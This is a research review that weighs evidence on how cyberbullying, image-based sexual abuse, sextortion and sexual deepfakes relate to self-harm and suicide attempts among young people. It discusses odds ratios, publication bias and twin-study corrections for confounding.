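In a cohort study, researchers ask pupils about bullying and later about self-harm, and they can account for pupils who were already harming themselves at the start. Morales-Arjona, Benítez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2024), in *Cyberbullying and Suicidal Behavior, Self-Harm, and Nonsuicidal Self-Injury*, found 19 such studies published up to July 2023. The evidence was strongest for suicidal thoughts, where 8 of 11 studies found a statistically significant association with cyberbullying. For self-harm, 2 of 5 studies found an association, and one of those found it only in girls. Five studies of self-injury without suicidal intent had conflicting results.

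Only one study analysed suicide attempts separately. It found an odds ratio of 1.88 (interval 1.08 to 3.29) after adjusting for other measured factors. The review's abstract gives the same ratio and interval for suicidal thoughts, so one of the two may be a misprint. The 1.88 should be checked against the original study before use.

Only two of the five cohort studies of self-harm in the review found a significant result, but small studies often miss effects that exist. If the true odds ratio were 1.5, a study of 1,000 pupils in which 100 were victims and 10% of the others harmed themselves would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. Five studies of that size would produce one or two significant results on average, which matches the review. This count therefore fits a modest effect quite well, but it fits an effect near zero combined with some selective publication too.

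*Relación entre suicidio, acoso y ciberacoso escolar* (Murias, 2025), a Spanish review of longitudinal studies, found no significantly higher risk of suicide among cyberbullied people. Most of the studies it reviewed measured suicidal behaviour with a single improvised question, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

*Cyberbullying victimization and mental health symptoms among children and adolescents* (Lee, Choo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 27 longitudinal studies and found a weak positive association between cyberbullying and later symptoms. It measured mental health symptoms in general, so it gives no odds ratio for self-harm, but the weak association makes a large one less plausible. If cyberbullying more than doubled the odds of self-harm, depression and anxiety would normally rise clearly too. *Long-term effects of cyberbullying victimisation on child and adolescent mental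 health* (2026), a summary by the Australian Institute of Family Studies, reports that depression and anxiety were the problems most clearly linked to cyberbullying, though the overall association was weak. Lee and colleagues also found larger effects in more recent publications, so the older studies may understate the harm of current online abuse.

One large cohort study found a stronger link. Nagata, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberbullying, mental health, and substance use experimentation among early adolescents*, followed 9,799 American children, mostly aged 11 and 12. Those who said they had ever been cyberbullied had 2.62 times the odds of suicidal behaviour a year later (interval 1.73 to 3.98), after adjusting for suicidal behaviour at the start of the year, family income, parental education and several other factors. This estimate is as high as the unadjusted figures from cross-sectional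 surveys, and the sample is far larger than in most cohort studies.

The 2.62 is for "suicidal behaviour", which covered everything from passive thoughts of death to attempts, so it does not apply to attempts alone. Only 2.8% of the children reported any such behaviour in the final year. The study also did not adjust for offline bullying. If about two-thirds of these victims were also bullied at school, as in Li and colleagues' data, that bullying accounts for part of the 2.62.

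Differences in follow-up length may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Morales-Arjona and colleagues recommend shorter intervals because suicidal feelings change quickly. A survey one or two years after the bullying could miss a crisis that lasted a few weeks. A weak long-term association is therefore compatible with a stronger short-term effect, which may matter more for sudden events such as the circulation of a fake nude.

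### What the questionnaires measure

Cyberbullying studies often measure different things, which makes their results harder to pool. According to Kasturiratna and colleagues, most meta-analyses define cyberbullying by the medium, such as texts or social media, although research suggests that young people distinguish between acts. One of the meta-analyses in their review studied online social exclusion. Only about half of cyberbullying scales come with statistics on their validity, and older scales do not cover newer methods of abuse.

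A pooled effect may understate the harm of the worst abuse. Li and colleagues note earlier research in which online insults and threats seemed less harmful than offline bullying, while abuse using images or videos seemed more harmful. Where a study reported results by frequency, John and colleagues used the result for the frequency closest to average, such as "sometimes" rather than "rarely" or "often". An odds ratio of 2.35 could therefore be too high for the causal effect of ordinary cyberbullying but too low for that of a sexual deepfake.

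Studies can overstate the link between cyberbullying and self-harm when the same young people report both. In 29 of the 33 articles John and colleagues reviewed, young people answered a questionnaire about themselves, usually covering both the bullying and the self-harm. A pupil who feels low may remember more hostile messages, or see hostility in ambiguous ones, and will also report more distress. The two answers would then be correlated even if the messages had no effect.

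Careless or joking answers inflate counts of rare experiences and can create an association between two experiences that are unrelated. Suppose 10% of pupils are victims of cyberbullying and 4% have attempted suicide, with no connection between the two. If 1% of pupils answer yes to both questions as a joke, the survey will show an odds ratio of about 3.5. If the same 1% answer at random, the odds ratio will be about 1.5. Good surveys remove many such answers, so this example illustrates how sensitive the method is to them but does not show that the published associations are false.

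Nagata and colleagues' study offers a partial check on children's own reports, because caregivers rated some of the outcomes. By those ratings, cyberbullied children had slightly more depressive problems a year later, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an odds ratio of roughly 1.2. The odds ratio for suicidal behaviour, which the children reported themselves, was 2.62. Some of the gap may come from having the same person report both the bullying and the outcome. But the gap doesn't measure the size of that bias, because the outcomes differ and parents often don't know about a child's suicidal thoughts.

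### Publication bias and the agreement between reviews

Researchers are more likely to submit studies that find an association, and journals are more likely to publish them. Reviewers usually check for this publication bias with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision and is lopsided if small studies with weak results are missing. John and colleagues saw no clear sign of bias, Lee and colleagues detected none, and Li and colleagues found it in only one analysis, of depression among victims of offline bullying.

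These checks are only mildly reassuring. Funnel plots work poorly with ten or so studies whose results vary as much as these do. They also cannot detect a common problem in large school surveys, where researchers can choose from hundreds of questions and may write up only the pairs that are related. John and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out publication bias, and they included only studies in English. The estimate for suicidal thoughts has already fallen as evidence accumulated, from 3.12 in Van Geel and colleagues' analysis to 2.15 in John and colleagues' analysis, which included 13 more studies.

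The field has many meta-analyses, but they add less certainty than their number suggests. Of the 56 in the umbrella review, 30 did not appraise the quality of the studies they pooled, and 26 did not search widely enough, for example because they left out unpublished work. Kasturiratna and colleagues nevertheless concluded that there was no discernible methodological bias, because every meta-analysis met at least six of the eleven criteria. That threshold is lenient, since a meta-analysis can meet six criteria without appraising the quality of its studies.

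The meta-analyses also agree partly because they count some of the same data. Seven of the studies in John and colleagues' review used the same question from the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, a recurring survey of American high school pupils, and Li and colleagues also included studies based on that survey. Most of the 56 did not report whether the bullying or the distress came first, so the "consequences" in the umbrella review are correlations.

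### Choosing a starting figure

The best uncorrected starting points are John and colleagues' odds ratios of 2.35 for self-harm, 2.57 for suicide attempts and 2.15 for suicidal thoughts, because they were pooled more cautiously than the three-group figures and their weaknesses are well documented. The analyst should then correct them for confounding. An analyst who starts instead from an adjusted figure, such as the 1.88 for attempts or the 1.8 implied by Barlett and colleagues' correlation, should list the factors it already accounts for and avoid discounting for them again.

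An estimate of suicide attempts needs a figure for attempts specifically, so neither the 2.10 for "any suicidal behaviour" nor Nagata and colleagues' 2.62 is suitable.

The baseline rate must also match the comparison group. Li and colleagues' three-group ratios are best applied to the suicide attempt rate among pupils who suffer no bullying. In the earlier example, that rate is 3%, while the average for all pupils is about 5.1% because it includes the victims. Applying the online-only ratio of 3.52 to the 3% rate gives an extra risk of 6.8 points. Applying it to the 5.1% average gives 10.8 points, which overstates the harm by almost 60%.

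Several signs suggest that somebody else's estimate started from the wrong figure:

- It applies 7.82, or another ratio for victims of both kinds of bullying, to everyone who has suffered online abuse. With the 3% baseline and 11% of pupils cyberbullied, this would attribute about 38% of all suicide attempts among pupils to cyberbullying. The 2.57 would attribute about 14%, which is already an uncorrected figure.
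- It gives 1.65 to 3.34 as the full range of uncertainty about AI-enabled harassment, when that is the uncertainty about an average across cyberbullying studies.
- It cites the 56 meta-analyses as 56 separate confirmations.
- It describes the effect as weak because most cohort studies of self-harm found nothing significant, without considering how large those studies were.
- It does not say whether the comparison group includes pupils whom others bully offline. Without that information, a reader cannot tell how much of the estimated harm happened online.

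## What studies of image-based abuse, sextortion and deepfakes find

Young Americans who suffered image-based abuse as children, but no physical sexual abuse, were twice as likely as their peers to have attempted suicide before they turned 18 (22% versus 11%). Adjusting for poverty and similar hardships lowers the odds ratio from about 2.3 to about 1.8. These results come from a single online survey. Most of the images must have been real, because most of the respondents grew up before AI image generators existed.

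No study appears to have compared self-harm among victims of sexual deepfakes with self-harm among similar people who were not victims. An estimate for deepfakes therefore has to rely on research on real images, and whether those findings apply to deepfakes is partly a matter of judgement.

### A much smaller literature

Cyberbullying research has produced at least 56 meta-analyses, but there is far less research on young people whose sexual images others have shared without consent. *The mental health and social implications of nonconsensual sharing of intimate images* (Schmidt, Varese and colleagues, 2023) reviewed that research and found only 13 qualifying articles among the 4,013 retrieved. Only five of the 13 contained quantitative evidence on mental health. Those five suggested that victims had more depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, but some of the 13 used unvalidated questionnaires,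 and most dealt more with sexting in general than with abuse.

The evidence on sextortion is similar. *The impacts of sexual extortion on minors*, a review from the Australian Institute of Criminology, covers 12 studies whose methods vary widely. Two report interviews with school counsellors in Israel, and one is a guide to financial crime from an Australian government agency. The review lists psychological harm, financial loss, further victimisation and involvement in offending among the effects on minors. Interviews and case reports are good evidence that these harms occur and of how they come about, but they can't show how much more common the harms are among victims than among other young people. The newest of the 12 studies dates from 2023, so the review provides little evidence about AI.

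### The best comparison available

The most useful evidence comes from the Digital Life Study, an online survey by researchers at the University of New Hampshire and their collaborators. Four of the papers below use its data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Mitchell, Colburn and colleagues (2025), in *Links between image-based sexual abuse and mental health in childhood*, analysed answers from 2,630 social media users aged 18 to 28 about their lives before 18. After adjusting for in-person sexual abuse and other childhood adversity, they found that among sexual minority respondents (those not exclusively heterosexual), victims of image-based abuse had 2.4 times the odds of a suicide attempt and 2.9 times the odds of self-injury without suicidal intent. Among gender minority respondents, such as transgender and non-binary people, victims had 3.1 times the odds of a suicide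 attempt. Both groups reported image-based abuse more often than other people, and these figures do not represent all teenagers.

*Cumulative determinants of adolescent health indicators* (2025) gives the rates for the whole sample, the same 2,630 people, divided into four groups. "Hands-on abuse" here means sexual contact by an adult. The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the published rates. The last two columns show predicted probabilities from a model that also accounts for age, sex, sexual and gender identity, race and ethnicity.

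| Experience before 18 | Share of sample | Attempted suicide before 18 | Odds ratio | Predicted probability, no hardships | Predicted probability, four or more hardships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | 45.7% | 11.0% | 1 | 9% | 24% |
| Image-based abuse only | 38.3% | 22.0% | 2.3 | 15% | 36% |
| Hands-on abuse only | 3.7% | 25.5% | 2.8 | 21% | 45% |
| Both | 12.4% | 41.7% | 5.8 | 25% | 52% |

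The hardships include unpaid bills, skipped meals, unstable housing, discrimination and a run-down neighbourhood. Respondents with no abuse averaged 0.76 hardships, and those with only image-based abuse averaged 1.30. Comparing people with the same number of hardships reduces the odds ratio for image-based abuse alone from 2.3 to about 1.8. Among people who had also suffered hands-on abuse, the odds ratio for image-based abuse is about 1.3 by the same method. The 1.3 is uncertain because only 32 people who had suffered hands-on abuse alone had attempted suicide before 18.

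The 1.8 may be too low because the hardship scale used for adjustment partly measures the abuse itself. Its discrimination questions cover being threatened or harassed, and some victims would say yes because of the image-based abuse. Adjusting for those answers removes part of the real effect. The 1.8 may also be too high, because the model does not adjust for earlier depression or for bullying at school.

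### What a survey of this kind can show

The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. To include as many victims as possible, they admitted only people who said they were at least slightly likely to send a sexual picture or to be asked for one. As a result, half the sample reported image-based abuse, compared with about 11% in national research. A quarter of the sample had attempted suicide before 18. Neither figure can be used to estimate how common these experiences are among young Americans.

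This kind of recruitment can bias a ratio between groups less than it biases a rate. The screening may even have improved the comparison, because it made the non-victims more like the victims in their attitude to sexual images. But the researchers point out that victims whom the abuse had made wary of sexual pictures might have answered "not at all likely" and been excluded. If those victims were in worse health, the survey understates the harm. It also omits people who had died.

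Like most cyberbullying surveys, this one cannot show whether the abuse or the suicide attempt came first, because it counts an attempt at 13 followed by abuse at 16 the same as abuse at 13 followed by an attempt at 16. Respondents were also recalling events that were sometimes a decade or more in the past, and those who had attempted suicide may have thought harder than others about what happened in their childhood.

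The groups are also less distinct than their labels suggest. The question on hands-on abuse covered only adult perpetrators, so people abused by a sibling or another pupil could be in either of the first two rows of the table. "Image-based abuse" also includes willingly sharing pictures with someone at least five years older and selling sexual pictures of oneself. One of the five questions covered pictures that someone had taken, shared or "made" without permission, and the researchers intended it to include doctored photographs. Because it combined these acts, it is impossible to tell from the answers which images were fake.

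Finally, the extra risk in the survey depends on its high baseline. The unadjusted extra risk is 11 points (22% minus 11%). If only 3% of non-victims attempted suicide, as in the previous section's example, an odds ratio of 2.3 would give an extra risk of 3.6 points, so using the survey's 11 points directly would triple the estimate.

### Which incidents hurt most

*Life impact following childhood Image-Based Sexual Abuse victimization* (2025) used the full Digital Life sample of 6,204 people, of whom 2,833 described 4,205 incidents of image-based abuse. In 29% of the incidents, the victim reported a significant or devastating effect on their adult life. The odds of a lasting effect were higher if the victim was younger when the abuse began, if it went on for longer, and if someone had taken or shared images without consent.

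These are victims' own judgements of the effect, without a comparison group, so the 29% does not measure added risk. It is more useful for showing how much the harm varies, since a large minority of incidents had what victims considered a significant effect and most did not. The link with sharing suggests that a deepfake that circulates around a school will do more harm than one that stays on the maker's phone.

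Fear that other people will see the pictures can last for years. Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Persisting Concerns About Image Exposure Among Survivors of Image-Based Sexual Exploitation*, asked 154 people aged 18 to 28 about 189 incidents in their childhoods. In 26% of the incidents, the victim was still highly concerned about others seeing the images. An earlier survey by Finkelhor, Turner and colleagues found that images produced by adults had no greater emotional impact than images produced by young people. This casts doubt on the common assumption that peers do less damage than adult offenders, at least for images.

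*Adolescent Responses to Coercive Requests for Sexual Images* (Jones and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the Digital Life Study, covers 1,886 incidents in which someone used threats or strong pressure to try to get a sexual image from a person under 18. The young person sent one in 56% of the incidents. Those who did had worse mental health than those who refused and were less likely to tell anybody. Thoughts of self-harm were among the outcomes that were more common after sending an image, according to *Teens Coerced Into Sharing Sexual Images Experience Significant Harm*, a summary of the study in Psychiatric News.

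This result compares people who gave in to coercion with people who refused, so it should not be used as the effect of coercion itself on mental health. The odds ratio was 1.10 (interval 1.04 to 1.17). If it compares the two groups directly, an outcome that affected 20% of those who refused would affect about 21.6% of those who complied. If it describes one step on a scale of symptoms, the total difference could be larger. An analyst would need to check which applies before using the number. Sending an image was also much more common when the pressure lasted over a month, so longer abuse may explain part of the difference.

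### Sextortion and self-harm

Thorn asked the 285 sextortion victims in its survey how they had responded to the threats, and 15% said they had physically hurt themselves. With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 19%. The self-harm rate was 28% among LGBTQ+ victims and 10% among others.

The overall rate was 15%, but it was 10% among men and boys and 11% among women and girls. These figures are consistent only if the remaining respondents, about 19 people, had a far higher rate, perhaps half or more. The 15% therefore depends heavily on a few people, and a repeat of the survey might produce a noticeably different number.

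Some of the self-harm was also part of the extortion. Nine per cent of the victims said the perpetrator had demanded that they hurt themselves, and the rate was higher among those who were 12 or younger at the time. An estimate should probably count this separately from self-harm as a way of coping with distress, since preventing it means stopping a particular kind of offender.

The 15% still puts the extra risk between zero, if all of these victims would have hurt themselves anyway, and 15 percentage points, if none would have. The true figure could be higher if some victims hurt themselves later without connecting it to the threats. Zero is conceivable, because 13.4% of all young people in the British twin study had harmed themselves between the ages of 12 and 18.

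The Cyberbullying Research Center reports a far stronger association in its May 2025 survey. Sextortion victims were nine times as likely as other teenagers to have seriously considered suicide, nearly 12 times as likely to have made a plan, and more than 19 times as likely to have attempted it. The Center does not say in its summary whether these figures are odds ratios or whether they are adjusted for other differences between the groups.

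The figure for attempts is too large to be the effect of sextortion. If 3% of the teenagers who were not victims had attempted suicide, then 57% of the victims had done so if 19 is a risk ratio, or 37% if it is an odds ratio. Even at 37%, sextortion would have caused nearly two-thirds of all teenage suicide attempts, since 15.4% of the teenagers were victims.

Careless or joking answers probably account for some of the association, but not all of it. If sextortion and suicide attempts were unconnected, about one respondent in 20 would have had to falsely answer yes to both questions to produce an odds ratio of 19. Blackmailers may also find it easier to trap teenagers who are already isolated or unwell, which would make the 19 misleading. Or teenagers may report crises that adults looking back have forgotten or no longer attribute to the same period, which would mean that the Digital Life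 figures are too low. A combination of these explanations seems likely, but 2.3 and 19 are too far apart to average.

In Thorn's survey, 13% of sextortion victims said someone had made a deepfake nude of them to use as a threat, and 23% said the blackmailer had passed off a picture of someone else as them. The deepfake group contains about 37 people. If they harmed themselves at the same rate as other victims, that would be five or six cases, far too few to tell whether a deepfake does more or less harm than a real picture.

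### What victims of deepfakes describe

The most direct evidence on deepfakes comes from interviews. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been victims, aged 18 to 49, and 10 who had been perpetrators, in June 2024.

The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and a lasting sense that they had lost control. One began to drink heavily. Several withdrew from social media or from other people, and others worried about what an employer might find years later. For some, the threat to make or share an image caused constant anxiety, even without any sign that one had circulated. These accounts closely resemble those of people whose real images were shared.

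They also described having to prove that the picture is fake, a burden that victims of real images do not face in the same way. One woman dreaded having to persuade a male police officer. The perpetrator had sent her fabricated images, insisted that they were really of her, and added that nobody else would be able to tell. Flynn and her co-authors treat this as a form of gaslighting, or manipulating a person into doubting their own perceptions.

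Interviews with 15 people cannot provide an effect size. The sample came from a research panel, there was no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that people with the most severe harm may not have volunteered. They list suicidal thoughts and suicide in a table of harms that deepfakes share with other image-based abuse, but the table combines their interviews with earlier literature, so it is not evidence that any of the 15 had been suicidal.

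Other sources describe similar harms but add no measurements. Culture Reframed, an organisation that campaigns on the harms of pornography, summarises research on Reddit posts in which victims of deepfake pornography reported emotional and relationship problems. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes humiliation, violation and anxiety among victims of entirely synthetic images. It also suggests that people with a history of sexual abuse may react differently when someone uses AI to make new images of them.

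The lack of a comparison study is partly due to the large sample it would need. If 3% of teenagers are victims and 3% of the others attempt suicide, researchers would need to survey nearly 8,000 teenagers to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2.3. A typical survey of 1,000 would include about 30 victims, and two of them might have attempted suicide. Self-harm is more common, so a sample of roughly 2,000 would be enough, which makes a useful study of that outcome feasible.

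### Whether a fake does as much harm as a real image

One argument that fake sexual images harm victims as much as real ones is that the harm comes partly from the reactions of classmates, relatives and colleagues, who will react the same way if they think the fake is real. Flynn and her co-authors interviewed a woman whose manager found a fake account in her name on an adult subscription site and assumed it was her second job.

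Identifying sexual content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of AI risks by a large group of experts. The report also cites an experiment in which warning labels raised the share of people who detected a fake video of a public figure only from 10.7% to 21.6%. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), participants said that people blamed and judged women even when they knew the content was fabricated. Proving that an image is fake offers little protection in such a community, because the shame comes from being associated with the image rather than from a belief about what the woman did.

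Fakes also last as long as real images, and deleting them may achieve less. Removing every copy of a real photograph solves the problem, at least in principle, but someone can make another fake from any ordinary picture of the victim.

The main reason to think deepfakes do less harm than real images is that victims can deny them. A person in a deepfake can truthfully say that it never happened, and friends and parents may believe this at once. The victim also has no decision to send an image to regret. In the study of coercive requests, young people who had sent an image had somewhat worse mental health than those who had refused, which fits the idea that complying adds shame or guilt. But the difference was small, and deepfake victims blame themselves too. One of the interviewed women said she did not feel like a victim and felt "part of it".

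Betrayal is another possible difference between sharing real private pictures and making deepfakes, though the distinction is often weak in practice. When a former partner shares a private picture, the victim loses a relationship of trust as well as privacy, whereas a stranger can make a deepfake from a school photograph. But according to Culture Reframed, perpetrators of deepfake pornography often targeted people in their close social networks, and one interviewed victim described feeling "really betrayed".

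A stronger reason to expect less harm from fakes is that many of the incidents the Digital Life survey counted as image-based abuse involved months of coercion, a sexual relationship with an adult, or the sale of images. These experiences are harmful apart from the images themselves, and a deepfake made by a classmate usually involves none of them. The odds ratios of 1.8 and 2.3 therefore include some harm that the images didn't cause, which probably makes them too high for a typical deepfake.

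Studies of how people judge deepfake abuse are weak evidence of how much it harms victims. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* cites a Thorn finding that 84% of teenagers and young adults recognise deepfake nudes as harmful to the person depicted, but nearly everyone would say the same of real images. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia to judge cases that differed in the victim's gender and race. Participants rated male victims as less harmed than female ones, and Black women as less harmed than white or Asian women. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims* reports an experiment in which 321 people judged it equally criminal to use someone's face or body in a deepfake, although the blame and harm they assigned to victims varied.

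Neither experiment compared a fake image with a real one. The ratings by gender and race also suggest that observers rely on stereotypes when they estimate harm, so even a well-designed comparison based on public opinion would be a poor substitute for measuring victims' symptoms.

### Choosing a figure for deepfakes

For suicide attempts after image-based abuse, the best starting point is the odds ratio of 2.3 from the whole Digital Life sample, or 1.8 after adjusting for hands-on abuse, hardship and demographic differences. The 2.3 is slightly lower than John and colleagues' pooled 2.57 for cyberbullying, so these data do not support the common assumption that image-based abuse has a much larger effect. However, many of the non-victims in the Digital Life survey had probably been bullied online, which would lower the survey's odds ratio.

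The survey provides no self-harm figure for its whole sample. The 2.9 from Mitchell and colleagues applies only to sexual minority respondents and to self-injury without suicidal intent. Until someone publishes a broader figure, the pooled 2.35 for cyberbullying is a reasonable substitute estimate for self-harm after image-based abuse.

A central estimate for deepfakes can reasonably use the same odds ratios as for real images, and a low estimate can halve the extra risk. With a 3% baseline, an odds ratio of 1.8 gives an extra risk of suicide attempts of about 2.3 percentage points, or 1.1 when halved. A high estimate could exceed the figures for real images, because of the burden of proof and the ease of making new fakes, but there is no measurement of how much higher it should be. Using the full extra risk instead of half doubles the total, while the plausible number of victims varies more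 than fivefold.

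## Correcting for confounding

Twin studies suggest that about half of the association between victimisation and self-harm remains after accounting for genes, upbringing and earlier difficulties. Applying that correction to cyberbullying lowers the pooled odds ratio for self-harm from 2.35 to about 1.5. For suicide attempts, the pooled odds ratio falls from 2.57 to between 1.2 and 1.5, and the evidence is compatible with no effect. These corrections have their own errors, some of which make the result too low and others too high.

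### The shared causes

Genetic influences account for up to two-thirds of the variation in children's exposure to bullying, according to *Concurrent and Longitudinal Contribution of Exposure to Bullying in Childhood*. Children inherit tendencies towards anxiety, impulsiveness or low mood, which affect how other children treat them. These tendencies also make self-harm more likely. Among the British twins that Baldwin and colleagues studied, genetic differences accounted for 58% of the variation in self-harm, 61% in suicidal ideation and 62% in suicide attempts.

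Family adversity, such as poverty or having violent or mentally ill parents, may also make a child an easier target at school and more likely to self-harm whether or not anyone bullies them. Earlier abuse often accompanies these problems. According to the introduction to *Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems*, a meta-analysis, maltreated children are more likely to have a family history of mental illness, to be poor and to experience bullying. Earlier distress can be a confounder too, because an unhappy child may attract bullies.

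### Why measured factors are not enough

Most researchers handle shared causes by measuring some of them and adjusting for them statistically. *Bullying victimisation, coping, and self-harm among adolescents from diverse inner-city London schools* followed 3,060 pupils aged 11 to 14 for a year. Those who reported bullying at the start had 1.66 times the risk of self-harm a year later, after adjustment for earlier self-harm, sex, age, ethnic group and free school meals. Of these, only free school meals describe the family, and they indicate little except its income. A child with violent but well-off parents would count as having no family adversity.

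Measured factors can account for much of the association between bullying and self-harm. *Bullying victimisation and risk of self harm in early adolescence* (Fisher, Moffitt and colleagues, 2012) found that children whose mothers reported frequent bullying had 3.53 times the risk of self-harm at 12. Adjusting for physical or sexual maltreatment, IQ, and emotional and behavioural problems at age 5 lowered this to 1.92. When the children reported the bullying, the same adjustment lowered the ratio only from 3.33 to 2.44. Neither result shows how much confounding remains.

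Adjusting for many measured factors can make confounding look minor when it is not. Baldwin and colleagues had 11 factors for each child, all recorded before the age of 12, which is more than most surveys collect. No single factor explained the association between victimisation and self-harm. Matching on all 11 together lowered the extra risk by only about 10% on average, whereas comparing twins lowered it much more.

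Measuring genes directly does not solve the problem. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants to estimate inherited risk of a condition. Vrijen, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic confounding in bullying research*, applied such a score to 1,604 Dutch adolescents and found that it explained 4% of the link between reported bullying at ages 11 to 14 and emotional problems at 16. But the score captured only about 1.5% of the variation in emotional problems, whereas twin studies put the total genetic contribution at about 50%. Vrijen and colleagues therefore estimated that a score capturing all the common variants would explain 21% of the link, and that one matching the twin estimates would explain all of it.

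The last figure is fragile because going from 1.5% to 50% multiplies the measured confounding by about 33, along with any error in it. Vrijen and colleagues urge caution about this step. Baldwin, Sallis and colleagues (2022), in *A genetically informed Registered Report on adverse childhood experiences and mental health*, found a similar jump among 11,407 British and American children. Polygenic scores explained 3% to 6% of the association between adversities such as maltreatment and later mental health problems, but 60% to 90% after scaling up. They warn against relying on the exact proportions, partly because the scores were for adult disorders and might exaggerate the confounding. The measured scores therefore give a low estimate of genetic confounding and the scaled-up scores a high one, and the range between them is too wide to be useful.

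*Causality and Pleiotropy in the Association Between Bullying Victimization in Adolescence* (Kretschmer, Tropf and Niezink, 2018), a twin analysis, gives an intermediate estimate. It attributes about 60% of the association between victimisation and later depressive episodes to a causal effect, and 40% to genes that influence both.

### How the British twin study made its correction

The study is useful because Baldwin and colleagues corrected the same data in several ways. They interviewed the twins at 18 about the years since they had turned 12, using 45 questions on seven types of victimisation: maltreatment, neglect, sexual victimisation, family violence, bullying by peers or siblings, cyber victimisation and crime. Different interviewers saw the two twins in each pair. Trained raters then scored each type as 0 (no exposure), 1 (probable or less severe) or 2 (definite or severe).

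Each person's exposure was the number of types with a score of 2. About 65% had none, 19% had one, 9% had two and 7% had three or more, whom the researchers treated as one group. The odds ratios are for each step up this scale.

The within-pair comparison tests whether the twin who experienced more types of victimisation was also more likely to have self-harmed. Poverty, parental mental illness and other conditions that both twins grew up with cannot explain a difference between them. Identical twins have the same genes, so inherited vulnerability cannot explain it either. Fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them removes only part of the genetic confounding.

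Twins can still differ in other ways, for example if one was more anxious at 10. To allow for this, Baldwin and colleagues used a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given history would become a victim. They calculated it from the 11 early factors: victimisation in childhood, social isolation, IQ, emotional problems, behavioural problems, self-harm and five personality traits. In the matching analysis, they paired each of 671 victimised adolescents with a non-victim who had nearly the same score, and each of 1,265 non-victims with a victim in the same way. Self-harm was 19.7 percentage points more common among the victims than among their matches, and suicide attempts were 8.1 points more common.

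The strictest analysis combined the two methods. It compared identical twins with each other and also accounted for the difference in their propensity scores.

| Outcome | Odds ratio per additional type, uncorrected (95% interval) | Identical twins, with propensity score (95% interval) | Share of the association left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 2.40 (2.11–2.74) | 1.45 (1.10–1.91) | 42% |
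| Self-harm | 2.38 (2.10–2.69) | 1.50 (1.18–1.91) | 47% |
| Suicide attempt | 3.14 (2.54–3.88) | 1.28 (0.83–1.98) | 22% |

The last column compares logarithms, because odds ratios multiply: the logarithm of 1.50 is 47% of the logarithm of 2.38.

The 1.50 is the effect of one more type of severe victimisation, though it is often misread as the effect of cyberbullying. Cyber victimisation was only one of the seven types. Baldwin and colleagues found that each type on its own was associated with more self-harm, but they ran the twin comparisons on the number of types, so the study has no corrected figure for online abuse. The 1.50 is an average across types that include parental maltreatment and sexual assault, which may do more damage than most online abuse.

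The scoring also makes the 1.50 hard to apply to AI-enabled harassment in two ways. A few cruel messages would probably have scored 1, which counted as no exposure, so the 1.50 does not cover mild cyberbullying. A sexual deepfake that circulated round a school might have scored 2 for both cyber and sexual victimisation. That would put the victim two steps up the scale, giving 1.50 × 1.50, or 2.25, if each type has the same effect.

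### The Swedish twins

A larger study provides the only corrected figure here for online bullying and suicide attempts. In *A Co-Twin Control Study of the Association Between Bullying Victimization and Self-Harm*, O'Reilly, Pettersson and colleagues used data on 13,852 Swedish twins born between 1994 and 1999. At 15, the twins answered 13 questions about bullying, covering the types of acts, how many people took part and how long it lasted. At 18, they reported whether they had ever deliberately injured themselves or attempted suicide.

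O'Reilly and colleagues combined the 13 answers into one score and measured the effect of each standard deviation (a measure of how much scores typically vary between people). They compared unrelated individuals, then twins within the same pair. Finally, they repeated the twin comparison after adjusting for problems that parents had reported when the twins were 9 or 12, including attention and conduct problems.

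| Exposure and outcome | Unrelated individuals | Within pairs | Within pairs, adjusted for childhood problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying score, self-harm | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 1.19 (1.09–1.30) | 1.14 (1.04–1.25) |
| Bullying score, suicide attempt | 1.68 (1.53–1.85) | 1.39 (1.17–1.66) | 1.25 (1.03–1.52) |
| Online bullying, suicide attempt | 3.51 (2.76–4.49) | not given | 1.73 (1.06–2.80) |

The Swedish ratios look much smaller than the British ones mainly because the units differ. Most pupils had experienced no bullying, so a badly bullied pupil is several standard deviations above the average. At three standard deviations, a ratio of 1.14 becomes about 1.5 and 1.25 becomes about 2.0, if the effect rises steadily with the score. After correction, 51% of the association remains for self-harm, close to the British 47%, and 43% remains for attempts, twice the British share.

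The 1.73 for online bullying comes from one question about hurtful messages, calls or pictures sent by phone or internet. Of the four kinds of bullying that O'Reilly and colleagues compared, online bullying had the largest corrected ratio for suicide attempts, but the interval is so wide that the ranking could be due to chance.

The Swedish correction is also less strict because about 69% of the sample were fraternal twins, so some genetic confounding remains. When O'Reilly and colleagues analysed identical twins separately, the estimates shrank by a similar amount but were too imprecise to be statistically significant. Around 40% of the answers on bullying and 44% of those on self-harm were missing, and people who skipped the survey at 15 were more likely to report self-harm or a suicide attempt at 18. O'Reilly and colleagues imputed the missing answers. Using only the 4,962 people with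 complete answers gave a larger corrected odds ratio for self-harm or a suicide attempt, 1.22 instead of 1.14.

### Younger twins and other designs

Fisher and colleagues also compared twins, using the same British cohort that Baldwin and colleagues later used, so the two studies are not independent. At age 12, 62 of 2,141 children had harmed themselves in the previous six months, according to their mothers. By the mothers' accounts, only one twin had been frequently bullied in 162 pairs. In those pairs, 13 of the bullied twins and 3 of the others had self-harmed, a ratio of 4.3 (interval 1.3 to 14.0). By the children's own accounts of bullying, there were 144 such pairs, in which 12 of the bullied twins and 7 of the others had self-harmed, a ratio of 1.7 (0.71 to 4.1).

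The 1.7 is probably the better estimate, because it is based on the children's accounts of bullying, and different people reported the bullying and the self-harm. For the 4.3, mothers reported both, and a mother who worries more about one twin may notice more bullying and more self-harm in that twin. Both ratios depend on fewer than 20 cases.

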